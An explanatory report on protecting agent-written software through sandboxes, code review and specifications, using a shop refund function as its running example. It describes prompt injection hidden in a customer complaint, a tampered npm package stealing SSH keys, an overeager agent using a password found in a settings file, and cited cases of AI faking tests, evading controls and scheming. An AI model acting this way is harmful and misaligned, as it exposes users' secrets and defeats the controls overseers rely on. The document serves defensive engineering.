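# Sandboxing, code review and specification-driven development as safeguards for agent-written software

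## How coding agents produce software, and where their work can be checked

A coding agent is an AI model that writes code from a developer's description of what the software should do. It edits files, runs commands and tests its own work. Developers try to keep the software safe and correct by writing down what the code must do before the agent starts, confining the agent while it works, and reviewing its changes before accepting them.

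Agents now write a large part of new software, though estimates of the share vary. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% by 2026, and the company's developers review it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its own model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. Both companies sell coding agents. Developers at large report a smaller share. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more than 15,000 developers surveyed by JetBrains said that agents had fully written, on average, about 47% of their previous month's code. That figure is rough because respondents picked from ranges, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

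The visible share is much smaller in public open-source projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public repositories, found that in March 2026 AI-attributed commits (recorded changes to the code) made up 6.7% of non-bot activity in the projects it followed, up from 1.6% in December 2025. The true share is probably higher, because a count like this can easily miss AI-written code that developers commit under their own names.

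### One change, from request to running software

Suppose an online shop wants its support staff to be able to refund payments. The developer gives the agent a one-line instruction to add a function (a named piece of code that the rest of the program can call) that takes an order and an amount and refunds that amount to the customer. The instruction leaves out who may call the function, what should happen if the amount exceeds the original payment, and what to do when the payment company's server doesn't respond.

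The agent first reads the repository, which holds the project's files and their history, to find out how the shop stores orders and takes payments. It then usually drafts a plan to write the function, connect it to the payment company's service, add a button to the staff page and write tests. The developer can correct the plan at this stage, when mistakes are still easy to fix.

The agent then edits code and runs commands. The model produces only text, so a program around it carries out each command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop can repeat many times. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allowed each agent up to 500 turns per task. In the shop, a command might install a software package, start a test copy of the order database or send a trial refund to the payment company. Each command runs with the agent's access,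 which may well be the developer's own, including passwords. Some teams use approval prompts, which are requests for a person to allow a single action before the agent takes it. Others use an action classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action in the person's place.

The agent also writes and runs tests, short programs that call the new code and compare the result with the expected one. One test might refund $20 of a $50 order and check that the customer gets $20 back and is still charged $30. If the test fails, the agent edits the code and runs the test again. The same agent often writes both the code and its tests, so a case it overlooked in one can easily be missing from the other.

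Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main code. Agents already do this in real projects, and some also review code, as Popescu, Gros and colleagues describe in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026). In code review, someone other than the author, or an automated reviewer, reads the change. An automated reviewer is a model that reads the pull request and comments on it. Anthropic has one read proposed changes to its own code before they can be merged, or accepted into the main code. After a change is merged, it is deployed, which means the shop's servers start running the new version and support staff start using the button. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and identified review as the bottleneck for agent-assisted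 work.

### Damage during the work, and faults in the code

An agent can do harm while it works, before anyone reviews its code. When it tests the refund function, it might send real refunds through the shop's live payment account, wipe the order table while resetting what looked like a test database, or print the payment service's secret key to a log that outsiders can read. These actions may leave no trace in the pull request that the reviewer sees.

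The code can also be wrong even when the session passes without incident. *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) lists the faults that matter most in financial and healthcare systems and uses a partial refund as one of its test tasks. Two of those faults apply to the shop's refund function, and the test with $20 and $50 misses both. The first is a duplicate refund. After the payment company sends out the $20, the connection can drop before the confirmation arrives, and the shop's server tries again. Unless the function attaches a unique key to each refund and checks for it, the customer receives $40. The second is a rounding error. Most programming languages by default store decimal fractions as binary approximations, so $1.10 plus $2.20 comes out slightly above $3.30. If a customer who paid $3.30 and has already had $1.10 back asks for the remaining $2.20, the function refuses because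 the total appears to exceed the payment.

Security holes are also this second kind of harm. If the function never checks who is calling it, any logged-in customer can refund any order.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (a statement of what the software must do, in ordinary or formal language) | Before the agent starts | Faulty code |
| Sandbox (an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can read, change and connect to) | While the agent works | Damage during the work |
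| Code review | After the pull request opens, before the merge | Faulty code |

A sandbox does nothing about the double refund, then, and a reviewer arrives too late to save the order table.

### Where the trouble comes from

The most ordinary cause is error. Anthropic's engineers give the example of an agent that misjudges what an action will affect, treating a shared resource as a test resource or someone else's branch (a separate line of work on the same code) as its own. The wiped order table is a mistake of this kind. The rounding bug is also an error, but a less noticeable one.

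A misread request is harder to spot, because the code does what the agent intended. For example, a shop might want refunds sent to the customer's card, but the agent builds store credit instead. The tests pass because they are based on the same misreading.

An agent can also overreach by understanding the task correctly but going beyond it. For example, an agent blocked by a missing permission might use a password it found in a settings file. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior, and tuned its action classifier for it and for honest mistakes because internal testing had turned up specific examples.

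Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in a file, web page or tool result to make an agent follow the outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives the developer's request, files, web pages and command output all as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which words carry the developer's authority. In the shop, the agent might open a customer's complaint to see how refunds go wrong, and the complaint might contain a sentence telling the agent to send the payment key somewhere.

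According to Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing*, a page in an online handbook, an agent's own permission settings remain vulnerable if the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these conditions should prevent the theft of the key. But the compromised agent could still delete files or write a weakness into the refund function for later use, so prompt injection can cause either kind of harm.

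Finally, the model itself might work against its user to pursue its own goal. Anthropic's engineers say they do "not currently see this in practice", though the company evaluates every model for it before release. This is the company's judgment of its own models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites published cases of AI systems faking tests, getting around system controls and showing signs of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal the user did not set. The line between working against the user and ordinary failure is blurry. An agent that fakes a test to make its task look finished has not made an honest mistake, but it need not have a long-term plan against anyone.

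Before an agent runs a dangerous command, the cause may not matter much. Anthropic's engineers say of their classifier that the defense is to block such a command whatever its cause. The cause of a problem in finished code probably matters more, since a reviewer who expects mistakes will read the code differently from one who suspects the agent of hiding something.

### How often the code is insecure

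Researchers have measured security flaws more than any other kind of fault. Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing these flaws, has tested more than 100 models. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, about 44% of code-generation tasks produced a known vulnerability when the prompt did not mention security. The pass rate was 56%, almost unchanged from 55% in the first report, while syntax errors have almost disappeared. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate at 68%, below the previous year's best of 72%, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

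Pass rates varied widely by type of vulnerability. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection, where a visitor's input alters a command to the database, but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. Veracode's explanation is that models can learn some defenses as repeatable patterns, while others depend on how input travels through the whole program. The breakdowns by model type presumably cover a different set of models from the overall average of 56%, because coding models average 51% and general-purpose models 52%, and no mixture of those gives 56%.

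A bigger limitation is that Veracode tested models on their own, without the tools of an agent, as the company acknowledged when it announced the results in *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Agents might do better because they can run their code, attack it and revise it.

On the hardest recent test of whether coding agents write secure code, most of the working code they produced was still vulnerable to attack. Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had six leading agents rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. They did this at three sizes, from a single function to a large part of a project, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and replayed an attack on it. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code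 that both worked and withstood the attack in 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. One agent wrote its own checks for an import feature and fixed a bug they exposed, then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

The six agents' code was most often secure where the defense was local to the lines they were writing, such as a check that data fits in the memory set aside for it. Pooled over all six, 34.3% of attempts on memory safety produced code that both worked and was secure. Where the defense was a policy that nobody had stated, the figure was much lower, at 18.3% for access control (who may do what) and 0.7% for flaws that expose information. The refund function needs such a policy, "Only support staff may issue refunds", and the one-line instruction doesn't contain it.

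Results vary widely between tests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best pairing of agent and model in SecureVibeBench produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of 105 tasks in C and C++, close to the result of Wu and colleagues. But in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's agent Claude Code produced working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts on 48 tasks. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues drew most of theirs from published vulnerabilities, favoring difficult ones, and every task covers a place where programmers had already made a mistake. Their figure therefore measures how often agents make mistakes in the same places. None of these numbers, including Veracode's 44%, is the chance that an ordinary piece of agent-written code is insecure, so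 they can't be used to estimate how much insecure code agents produce overall.

The surrounding code also affects how secure an agent's code is. In the experiments in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), all five agents wrote much less secure C and C++ when similar code elsewhere in the repository was insecure, even though the task was the same. If the shop's existing payment code is insecure, the refund function is likely to be insecure as well.

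Asking for secure code helps, but how much is unclear. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, the share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol and by at least 15 percentage points for two other models, but barely changed for a fourth. In the Claude Code test, a security-focused prompt raised that share only from 86.7% to 87.9%, because more of the code was secure but less of it worked.

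### Which check to rely on

Everyone in this debate would check agent-written code before shipping it, but they disagree about which check to rely on most. Some favor confining agents, because they expect agents to go wrong occasionally and want to control what they can reach. Agentic Software Engineering's handbook calls for sandboxing as standard practice. Others would rely on human reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues go further than review. They want the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it to an auditor without AI help, and work on it to halt if they can't.

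A third group starts from specifications. Dhuri argues that generated code fails because developers leave things they know out of the prompt. The refund instruction is an example. A related but much stricter approach is formal verification, which relies on a machine-checked proof that code meets a specification written in a formal language. Others would rely on checking models, which are automated reviewers and action classifiers that can keep pace with an agent because they are also software.

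Few people hold only one of these positions. Anthropic runs an automated reviewer on its code, while its engineers direct and review the work. It has also built an action classifier. Bodkin and colleagues present their audits as a complement to technical controls on the agent.

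## Confining the agent in a sandbox

The main argument for a sandbox is that it still works when the agent misbehaves and nobody is watching. An approval prompt works only if the developer reads it, and training works only if the model behaves as its makers intended. A sandbox depends on neither, because the operating system blocks forbidden actions, whoever or whatever requests them. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, stresses in its documentation that a sandbox does not rely on the agent following instructions. Docker's sandbox lets agents run without approval prompts by default, which the company justifies by saying that "the boundary is infrastructure, not the agent's judgment".

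Permission rules and action classifiers judge a command before it runs, largely from its text, so they can miss a harmless-looking test command that starts a file-deleting script. In a sandbox, the operating system restricts the program while it runs. As Anthropic points out, the restrictions therefore hold even if a command does more than its name suggests.

The idea of confining a program is much older than coding agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could let someone else's program work on private data without the program leaking that data to the program's owner. Lampson listed routes that a designer might overlook, such as hiding information in the bill for the service or in how heavily the program loads the machine. He also concluded that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must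 be confined too.

Coding agents fit Lampson's problem awkwardly in one respect, because the model usually runs on its provider's computers. The files the agent reads go there with or without a sandbox, as Anthropic notes in *Choose a sandbox environment*, so a sandbox can help keep the shop's data from strangers but not from the company that runs the model.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access it needs for its job. The agent writing the refund function needs to change the shop's code and run its tests, but it doesn't need the keys to the live servers or a connection to every address on the internet.

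Sandboxing also reduces interruptions. Someone who clicks "approve" all day tends to stop reading, a problem that Anthropic calls approval fatigue. If the sandbox already limits what a command can do, the agent can run it without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, because prompts would have fallen just as far if Anthropic had approved the same commands automatically without a sandbox. Developers may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure that.

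### How the limits work

A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The kernel normally checks only whether the user who started the program has access. For an agent's commands, that user is usually the developer. A sandbox adds rules for those commands, and the kernel blocks any system call that breaks them.

Claude Code's file rules are fairly typical. Once the sandbox is on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the developer has added. But they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the developer blocks those files. This is probably for convenience, since programming tools read libraries and settings from all over a machine. However, it goes against another of Saltzer and Schroeder's recommendations, that systems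 should refuse access unless a rule grants it.

The network rules do follow that advice. On Linux, a sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct connection to the network and can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on. When the command requests a website, the proxy checks the site's name against a list of allowed domains, which starts out empty. If the name isn't on the list, Claude Code typically asks the developer for permission. If it is, the proxy looks up the address and blocks the connection if the name leads only to the developer's own machine or to certain other local addresses, including the one from which programs on a cloud server can often fetch credentials. The proxy doesn't normally decrypt the traffic, so it restricts where data can go without checking what the data contains.

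Under this design, programs that ignore the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed address. On Linux, a sandboxed command also can't connect directly to a database running outside the sandbox on the same machine. If the shop's agent needs to test a refund against a copy of the order database, the developer may have to let that command run outside the sandbox, with no limits on file or network access.

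The operating system applies the sandbox's rules to the first program the agent starts and to all its child processes, the other programs that it launches, as Lampson required. Without this coverage, the rules would be worth little, because running the tests can start dozens of child processes. In Claude Code, though, the sandbox covers only programs started through a shell command, which is a line of text that tells the computer to run a program. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead.

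Some files in the project folder need protection even though the agent may write to the rest. Git, which most developers use to record changes, can run small scripts called hooks, for example whenever someone commits code. If an agent could write a hook, the developer's next commit might run it outside the sandbox with full access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to hooks, to the startup files that a terminal runs when it opens, and to the agent's own settings. A developer can lift this protection only by turning off all the file limits. Zed's agent can't even request write access to the folder where Git keeps its hooks.

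On Apple's macOS, a framework called Seatbelt enforces both kinds of limit. It takes a profile, which is a list of rules about files, network connections and other behavior, and applies it to a program and its children. Linux products combine several tools:

- Bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the computer. It uses a kernel feature called namespaces to build a file system in which only chosen folders appear or accept changes, and it can give the program a private network that leads nowhere.
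- Landlock leaves the program's view as it is, and restricts which files the program may open or change.
- Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can stop a program from opening network connections, but it can't tell one file from another by name.

The combinations vary between agents and have changed over time. In November 2025, OpenAI's agent Codex used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network, according to the programmer Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). It now uses bubblewrap and seccomp, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, uses Landlock and falls back on bubblewrap, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks a type of local connection through which a command might get another program on the machine to act for it.

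### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both network connections and file writes to be effective. If it limited only connections, a hijacked agent could change a file that the developer's terminal runs at startup. The next terminal window would then run the altered file, and its connections would not go through the proxy.

If the sandbox limits file writes but leaves the network open, a command could read the developer's private keys and send them anywhere. Blocking reads outside the project would protect the keys, but not the shop's code or any customer data in the project folder, because the agent needs to read that folder to do its job.

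### Installing a package that steals a key

Anthropic lists harmful packages among the dangers that a sandbox limits. These packages can cause damage even when the agent itself does nothing wrong. Suppose the agent working on the refund function installs a library for the payment company's service from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. A package can include an install script, which runs on the developer's machine during installation. An attacker has tampered with this package so that its script tries to read the developer's private SSH key, which proves the developer's identity to servers, and send it to the attacker.

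Without a sandbox, the developer might see a prompt to approve an ordinary installation command that contains no reference to a key. Once the developer approves it, the installation script runs with the developer's full access and can send the key elsewhere.

With Claude Code's sandbox switched on and its other settings left alone, the installation goes differently:

1. The installer tries to reach the npm registry. The registry isn't on the list of allowed domains yet, so Claude Code asks the developer, who agrees.
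2. The installer starts the install script. The script is a child process, so the same limits apply to it.
3. The script reads the key. This works, because the default rules allow it. It would have failed if the developer had put the folder of SSH keys off limits.
4. The script tries to send the key. A direct connection fails. If the script goes through the proxy instead, the attacker's domain isn't on the list, and Claude Code asks the developer about it.
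5. The script tries to leave behind something that will run later without a sandbox. It can't write to the startup files in the developer's home folder, which is outside the project, or to the protected files inside the project.

The fourth step depends on a person's attention, which the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer in a hurry could approve the strange domain, assuming that the installation needs it. Claude Code has a strict setting that avoids this by refusing every unlisted domain without asking. In its auto mode, the agent names in advance the domains that a command needs, and an action classifier reviews them together with the command. The proxy then refuses any domain that isn't on an approved list.

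If nobody approves the attacker's domain, the key stays on the machine. The package also stays, and its script could still change the shop's code in the project folder. If nobody notices the tampering, the shop's servers may later run the package as part of the refund function.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is a process sandbox, which restricts individual programs on the developer's own system. The alternatives put the agent in a separate environment and differ mainly in how much that environment shares with the host, the machine it runs on.

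A container has its own files and installed programs but uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel, and runs it as an ordinary program. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* explains that gVisor intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that leave out most of that hardware, so they start faster and use less memory.

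| Type | Shared with the host | Cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, installed programs, most files for reading | Little setup, but some tools fail | Blocks changes outside chosen folders and unapproved connections |
| Container | Kernel, and any folders the developer passes in | Needs container software and an image with the project's tools | Also hides the host's other files |
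| Container with gVisor | Folders passed in, with gVisor's kernel in front of the host's | Linux only, extra setup, slower when programs make many system calls | Also keeps the container's system calls away from the host's kernel |
| Small virtual machine | Physical hardware, and any folders passed in | Memory for a second operating system, and the most setup if done by hand | Also separates the kernels, so a break-in to the agent's kernel doesn't by itself reach the host's |

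A flaw in a shared kernel can let a program escape its sandbox. Google calls gVisor the strongest isolation among the options for Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the terminal. Anthropic ranks virtual machines strongest, but Google's list doesn't include them. Containers and virtual machines don't restrict network access by themselves, so the developer still needs a firewall or a proxy. The project folder stays exposed in all four types of sandbox because the agent has to change it.

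Some work practically requires a stronger type of sandbox. Developers often use Docker to run containers, but Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's process sandbox. Giving that sandbox access to the host's copy of Docker would effectively give it control of the host. A microVM can have its own private copy instead, and Docker promotes microVMs on this basis. The software that runs virtual machines can still have flaws, so Docker's claim that there is "no path back to the host" is too strong.

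Anthropic also recommends against relying on Claude Code's built-in sandbox alone when nobody is supervising the agent, because the agent's file tools and helper programs run outside it. A container or virtual machine can hold the whole agent. A separate Anthropic tool, still in beta, can do the same by applying the process sandbox to everything the agent runs.

Sandboxes also differ in how long they last. Many are deleted after one task, which removes anything a bad package left behind, but tools then have to be reinstalled for the next session. Agentic Software Engineering describes an alternative called Sprites, which are persistent microVMs that can save their entire state and return to it later. Git can restore the shop's code, but it doesn't track installed packages or the state of the system. If the agent wiped a test database inside a Sprite, the developer could restore it from a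 saved state.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Cloud services that run agents on their own machines keep credentials outside the sandbox so that a program inside can't steal them. For example, Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and the developer's GitHub token stays outside it. The token is the credential that lets a program change repositories hosted on GitHub.

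The agent still has to send its work to GitHub. The git program in the sandbox logs in to a proxy outside it with a separate, limited credential. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the operation, for instance whether the agent is sending changes only to the branch set up for the task. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the developer's GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub. If the agent tries to write to the shop's main branch, by mistake or on an attacker's orders, the proxy blocks the request. Someone who copied the limited credential would not have the developer's token.

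The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex runs in two phases. The setup phase has network access for installing packages and access to any secrets the developer has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the developer opens the network. This protects the secrets from the agent, but probably not from a package installed during setup. The tampered package in the example would run its script while both the secrets and the network were available.

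Sandboxes on developers' own machines can keep some credentials away from the agent. Claude Code can show sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real credential. Its proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved sites, which requires decrypting the traffic. When an agent in one of Docker's microVMs signs in to Cursor, a proxy intercepts the login and keeps the credentials on the host.

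### What four coding agents do by default

Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor all have sandboxes, but only Codex and Cursor turn theirs on by default. The last three columns of the table describe each local sandbox when it is on.

| Agent | On by default? | Commands can write to | Reading outside the project | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Project and temporary folders | Allowed, with few exceptions | No domains until someone approves them |
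| Codex | Yes | Project and temporary folders | No limit among the main defaults that OpenAI lists | Off |
| Cursor | Yes, for shell commands that can run in it | Project and temporary folders | Allowed | Built-in list of package registries and developer sites |
| Gemini CLI (macOS profile) | No, unless the user turns on automatic approval of every action | Project folder and a few others | Allowed | Open |

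Codex has the strictest defaults of the four. It makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, not just the hooks, and asks for approval before running a command that needs the network. In folders without version control, where a bad change is harder to undo, it recommends starting the agent without write permission. Its web search normally uses stored results instead of live pages to reduce the risk of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes stricter rules used inside the company, which require the sandbox, allow expected network destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

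Claude Code leaves more to the developer. If its sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, it runs commands without one unless the developer has set it to stop. It also runs them without a sandbox on Windows, except inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after a person or an action classifier approves. Developers can turn these retries off.

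Since May 2026, Cursor has recommended a mode in which commands on the user's allowlist run immediately and others run in the sandbox where possible. Commands that need more access go to an action classifier. An option added in October 2026 makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project. Without that option, the folder that holds SSH keys is always readable, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*.

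Gemini CLI's sandbox is off by default, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*. Google cut off free users and individual subscribers from the agent on June 18, 2026 (*Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*). It kept access for companies with licenses and people with paid keys, and is moving everyone else to a successor, Antigravity CLI (*An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*, 2026). The blogger DeepakNess found that Google's wider Antigravity platform also had terminal sandboxing off by default, although this might change, according to the documentation quoted in the post.

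The tampered package would have different effects in each tool. Claude Code and Gemini CLI run without a sandbox by default, so only the approval prompt for the installation could prevent the theft. Turning on Gemini CLI's default macOS profile wouldn't help, because it allows the script to read the key and send it out. In Codex, the installation stops until someone approves network access. If the developer turns on the network without also setting up the optional list of allowed domains, the install script gets the same open connection as the installer. In Cursor, the npm registry is on the built-in list of allowed domains, so the installation can go ahead without a prompt. The script can read the key, but the sandbox blocks a connection to the attacker's own server. However, the list also includes github.com, and Anthropic warns that data can leak out when such a broad domain is allowed.

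## Having a person review every change

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do while it works, but it doesn't show whether the refund function is correct or whether the shop needs it. Supporters of human review want someone other than the author to settle those questions before the merge. They argue that somebody has to understand the code, because the shop will eventually need to repair or change it, and judge whether it belongs in the project, because the shop must maintain every function it accepts. They also argue that if the function refunds the wrong customers, a person has to answer for it, which a model can't do. Under the rules of LLVM, a large open-source project that builds compilers (programs that translate source code into processor instructions), the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable", whatever tools they used.

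Few people propose giving up human review. Of the 44 documents in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) that took a position on pull requests, 11 proposed replacing them with another unit of work and 12 proposed restricting who may submit them. Only one proposed eliminating both pull requests and human review.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal procedure for reviewing code in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A team of about four people, usually including the program's designer, its programmer and a tester, studied the code in advance and then met for up to two hours. One of them talked through the code piece by piece while the others looked for errors. They recorded the errors, and the programmer fixed them after the meeting. A moderator then checked the fixes.

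Meetings like these were slow to arrange, and many teams later dropped them. Open-source developers, who often lived in different countries, emailed each other proposed changes instead. GitHub, which opened in 2008, made the pull request popular. A pull request shows the lines a change adds and removes. Reviewers comment on those lines, and the author replies or revises the code.

Code review does more than find bugs. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes several of the early studies. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) found that most of the defects reviewers caught made the code harder to understand or change, without affecting what the program visibly did. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that review spread knowledge of the code, kept teams aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions. They also found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding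 the change.

Google's study, *Modern Code Review* (2018), by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, drew on interviews, a survey and the records of about nine million reviewed changes. Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. By 2018 its developers also expected review to teach newcomers, keep the code consistent, prevent accidents and stop anyone from adding code unchecked. The median change was 24 lines, and most changes had a single reviewer.

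Some of these benefits depend on who wrote the code. A junior developer who learns from a review comment will probably write better code later, but a coding agent usually starts its next session without the comment unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions.

### What each rule prevents

On GitHub, a project can set conditions for merging a pull request. Suppose the shop requires one approval. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so no developer acting alone can put code on the payment servers, whether carelessly or on purpose. The reviewer also may not share the author's assumptions.

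The shop can name owners for parts of its code and require, for example, that the payments team approve any change to the payment folder. Without this rule, a colleague who has never worked on payments could approve a change to the refund function. In another study that Farrag summarizes, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) found that modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. This is a correlation, but it fits the Microsoft finding that reviewers struggle most with understanding the code.

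GitHub can also cancel an approval when the author adds new commits. Without this setting, an author could get one version approved and merge another. The setting probably matters more with agents, which can rewrite a pull request within minutes of a comment.

Teams more often keep changes small by custom than by enforcing a limit in their tools. A reviewer can follow 30 lines of refund logic, but may skim the same 30 lines in a pull request that also reorganizes the staff page. Bosu and colleagues (2015) found that the share of useful comments fell as changes touched more files.

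Most teams run the automated tests before anyone reads the code. This saves reviewers from studying code that doesn't work, and it can reveal damage in parts of the shop that they wouldn't think to check. Reviewers can then focus on what the tests don't cover.

The ban on approving your own work is harder to apply when an agent writes the code. Many agents' pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works in the repository, as Farrag notes. GitHub then treats that developer as the author, so somebody else has to approve. But if the agent has its own account, the developer who prompted it could approve the result without a second person looking at it. GitHub launched its own Copilot agent in 2025 with a rule against this. The rule makes sense, because a developer who forgot to tell the agent who may issue refunds could easily miss the same omission when reading the code.

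### What reviewers lose when the author is an agent

Reviewers normally judge a change partly by what they know of its author. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. For human-written code, 77.9% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust. An agent has no comparable record in the project, and only 32.3% said they considered the AI tool's reputation, while 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted it. Initially, 64.9% trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 10.9% trusted them more.

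The person who prompted the agent is a poor substitute for an author, because they may not have read the code and may not know why the agent chose its approach. One respondent said, "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to". When checking difficult logic, 70.9% of respondents would ask a human author for clarification, but only 50.0% would ask the prompter of an AI-written change.

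Reviewers also learn less from how the code looks. Tidy code and a clear description are at least weak evidence that a human author took care, but agents can produce both even when they have misunderstood the task. Among the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as unwritten constraints and existing components that the agent had overlooked.

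### What reviewers raise on agents' pull requests

*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) draws on 19,450 comments that reviewers left on lines of code in 3,177 pull requests written by agents. The pull requests all came from open-source projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). A language model sorted the comments into 12 themes and gave usable answers for 19,007 of them.

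The most common theme, at 38.5%, was whether the code worked correctly and how it implemented features. Restructuring and removing redundant code followed at 14%, then documentation (11.4%), style and formatting (10.3%) and requests to undo changes (10%). Testing accounted for a little over 5%, and security for 2.9%. The remaining comments concerned dependencies, build settings, performance, automated workflows and command-line tools.

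Security came up less often than style, but it may have mattered more to the outcome. It was the main theme in 5.6% of the pull requests that projects closed without merging, compared with 3.1% of those they merged. Documentation was the main theme in 6.4% of the unmerged pull requests and 12.5% of the merged ones. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers put effort into polishing a change once they consider its logic sound. The smaller differences they found for testing and style could be due to chance, because they compared many themes without correcting for the number of comparisons.

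These shares are approximate. The model agreed with the only human annotator on about 79% of a sample of 571 comments. Haider and Zimmermann do not describe removing comments by automated reviewers, so some of the "reviewers" may have been models. An earlier study, as summarized by Farrag, found such comments more often on agents' pull requests than on people's. The pull requests also date from before 2026, and agents have improved since.

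The themes also can't show whether agents draw different complaints than people do, because there was no comparison group of pull requests written by people. Farrag made a narrower comparison. He left out comments by bots and counted those that named existing code outside the change, such as a function the author could have used. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% did so, and the true share is probably higher because his method misses many references. These comments were more common in larger projects for both agents' and people's pull requests, and he found no robust difference between the two. He had expected agents to need more of these pointers in larger projects, since an agent works only from the parts of a repository that it receives or finds. One possible reason he didn't find this is that many of the agents were working for developers who knew the project well.

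### What evidence reviewers want

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Respondents also wanted different evidence, as the table shows.

| Respondents who would ... | Written by a person | Written mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
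| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause the review because nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Find a summary of what AI wrote and what a person edited especially useful | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Find a statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change especially useful | 16.3% | 33.9% |

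Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when AI had written the code (65.0%, against 52.1% for code written by people), but less likely to consider tests sufficient grounds for approval. This is reasonable, because a reviewer can learn a lot from running the tests, but the agent often writes them too, so a pass doesn't prove the code is correct.

Respondents were about equally interested in having a named person maintain the code for AI-written and human changes, at 12.6% and 13.8%. For AI-written changes, they were more likely to want a submitter who says they can explain the change, and recording a name would not meet that demand.

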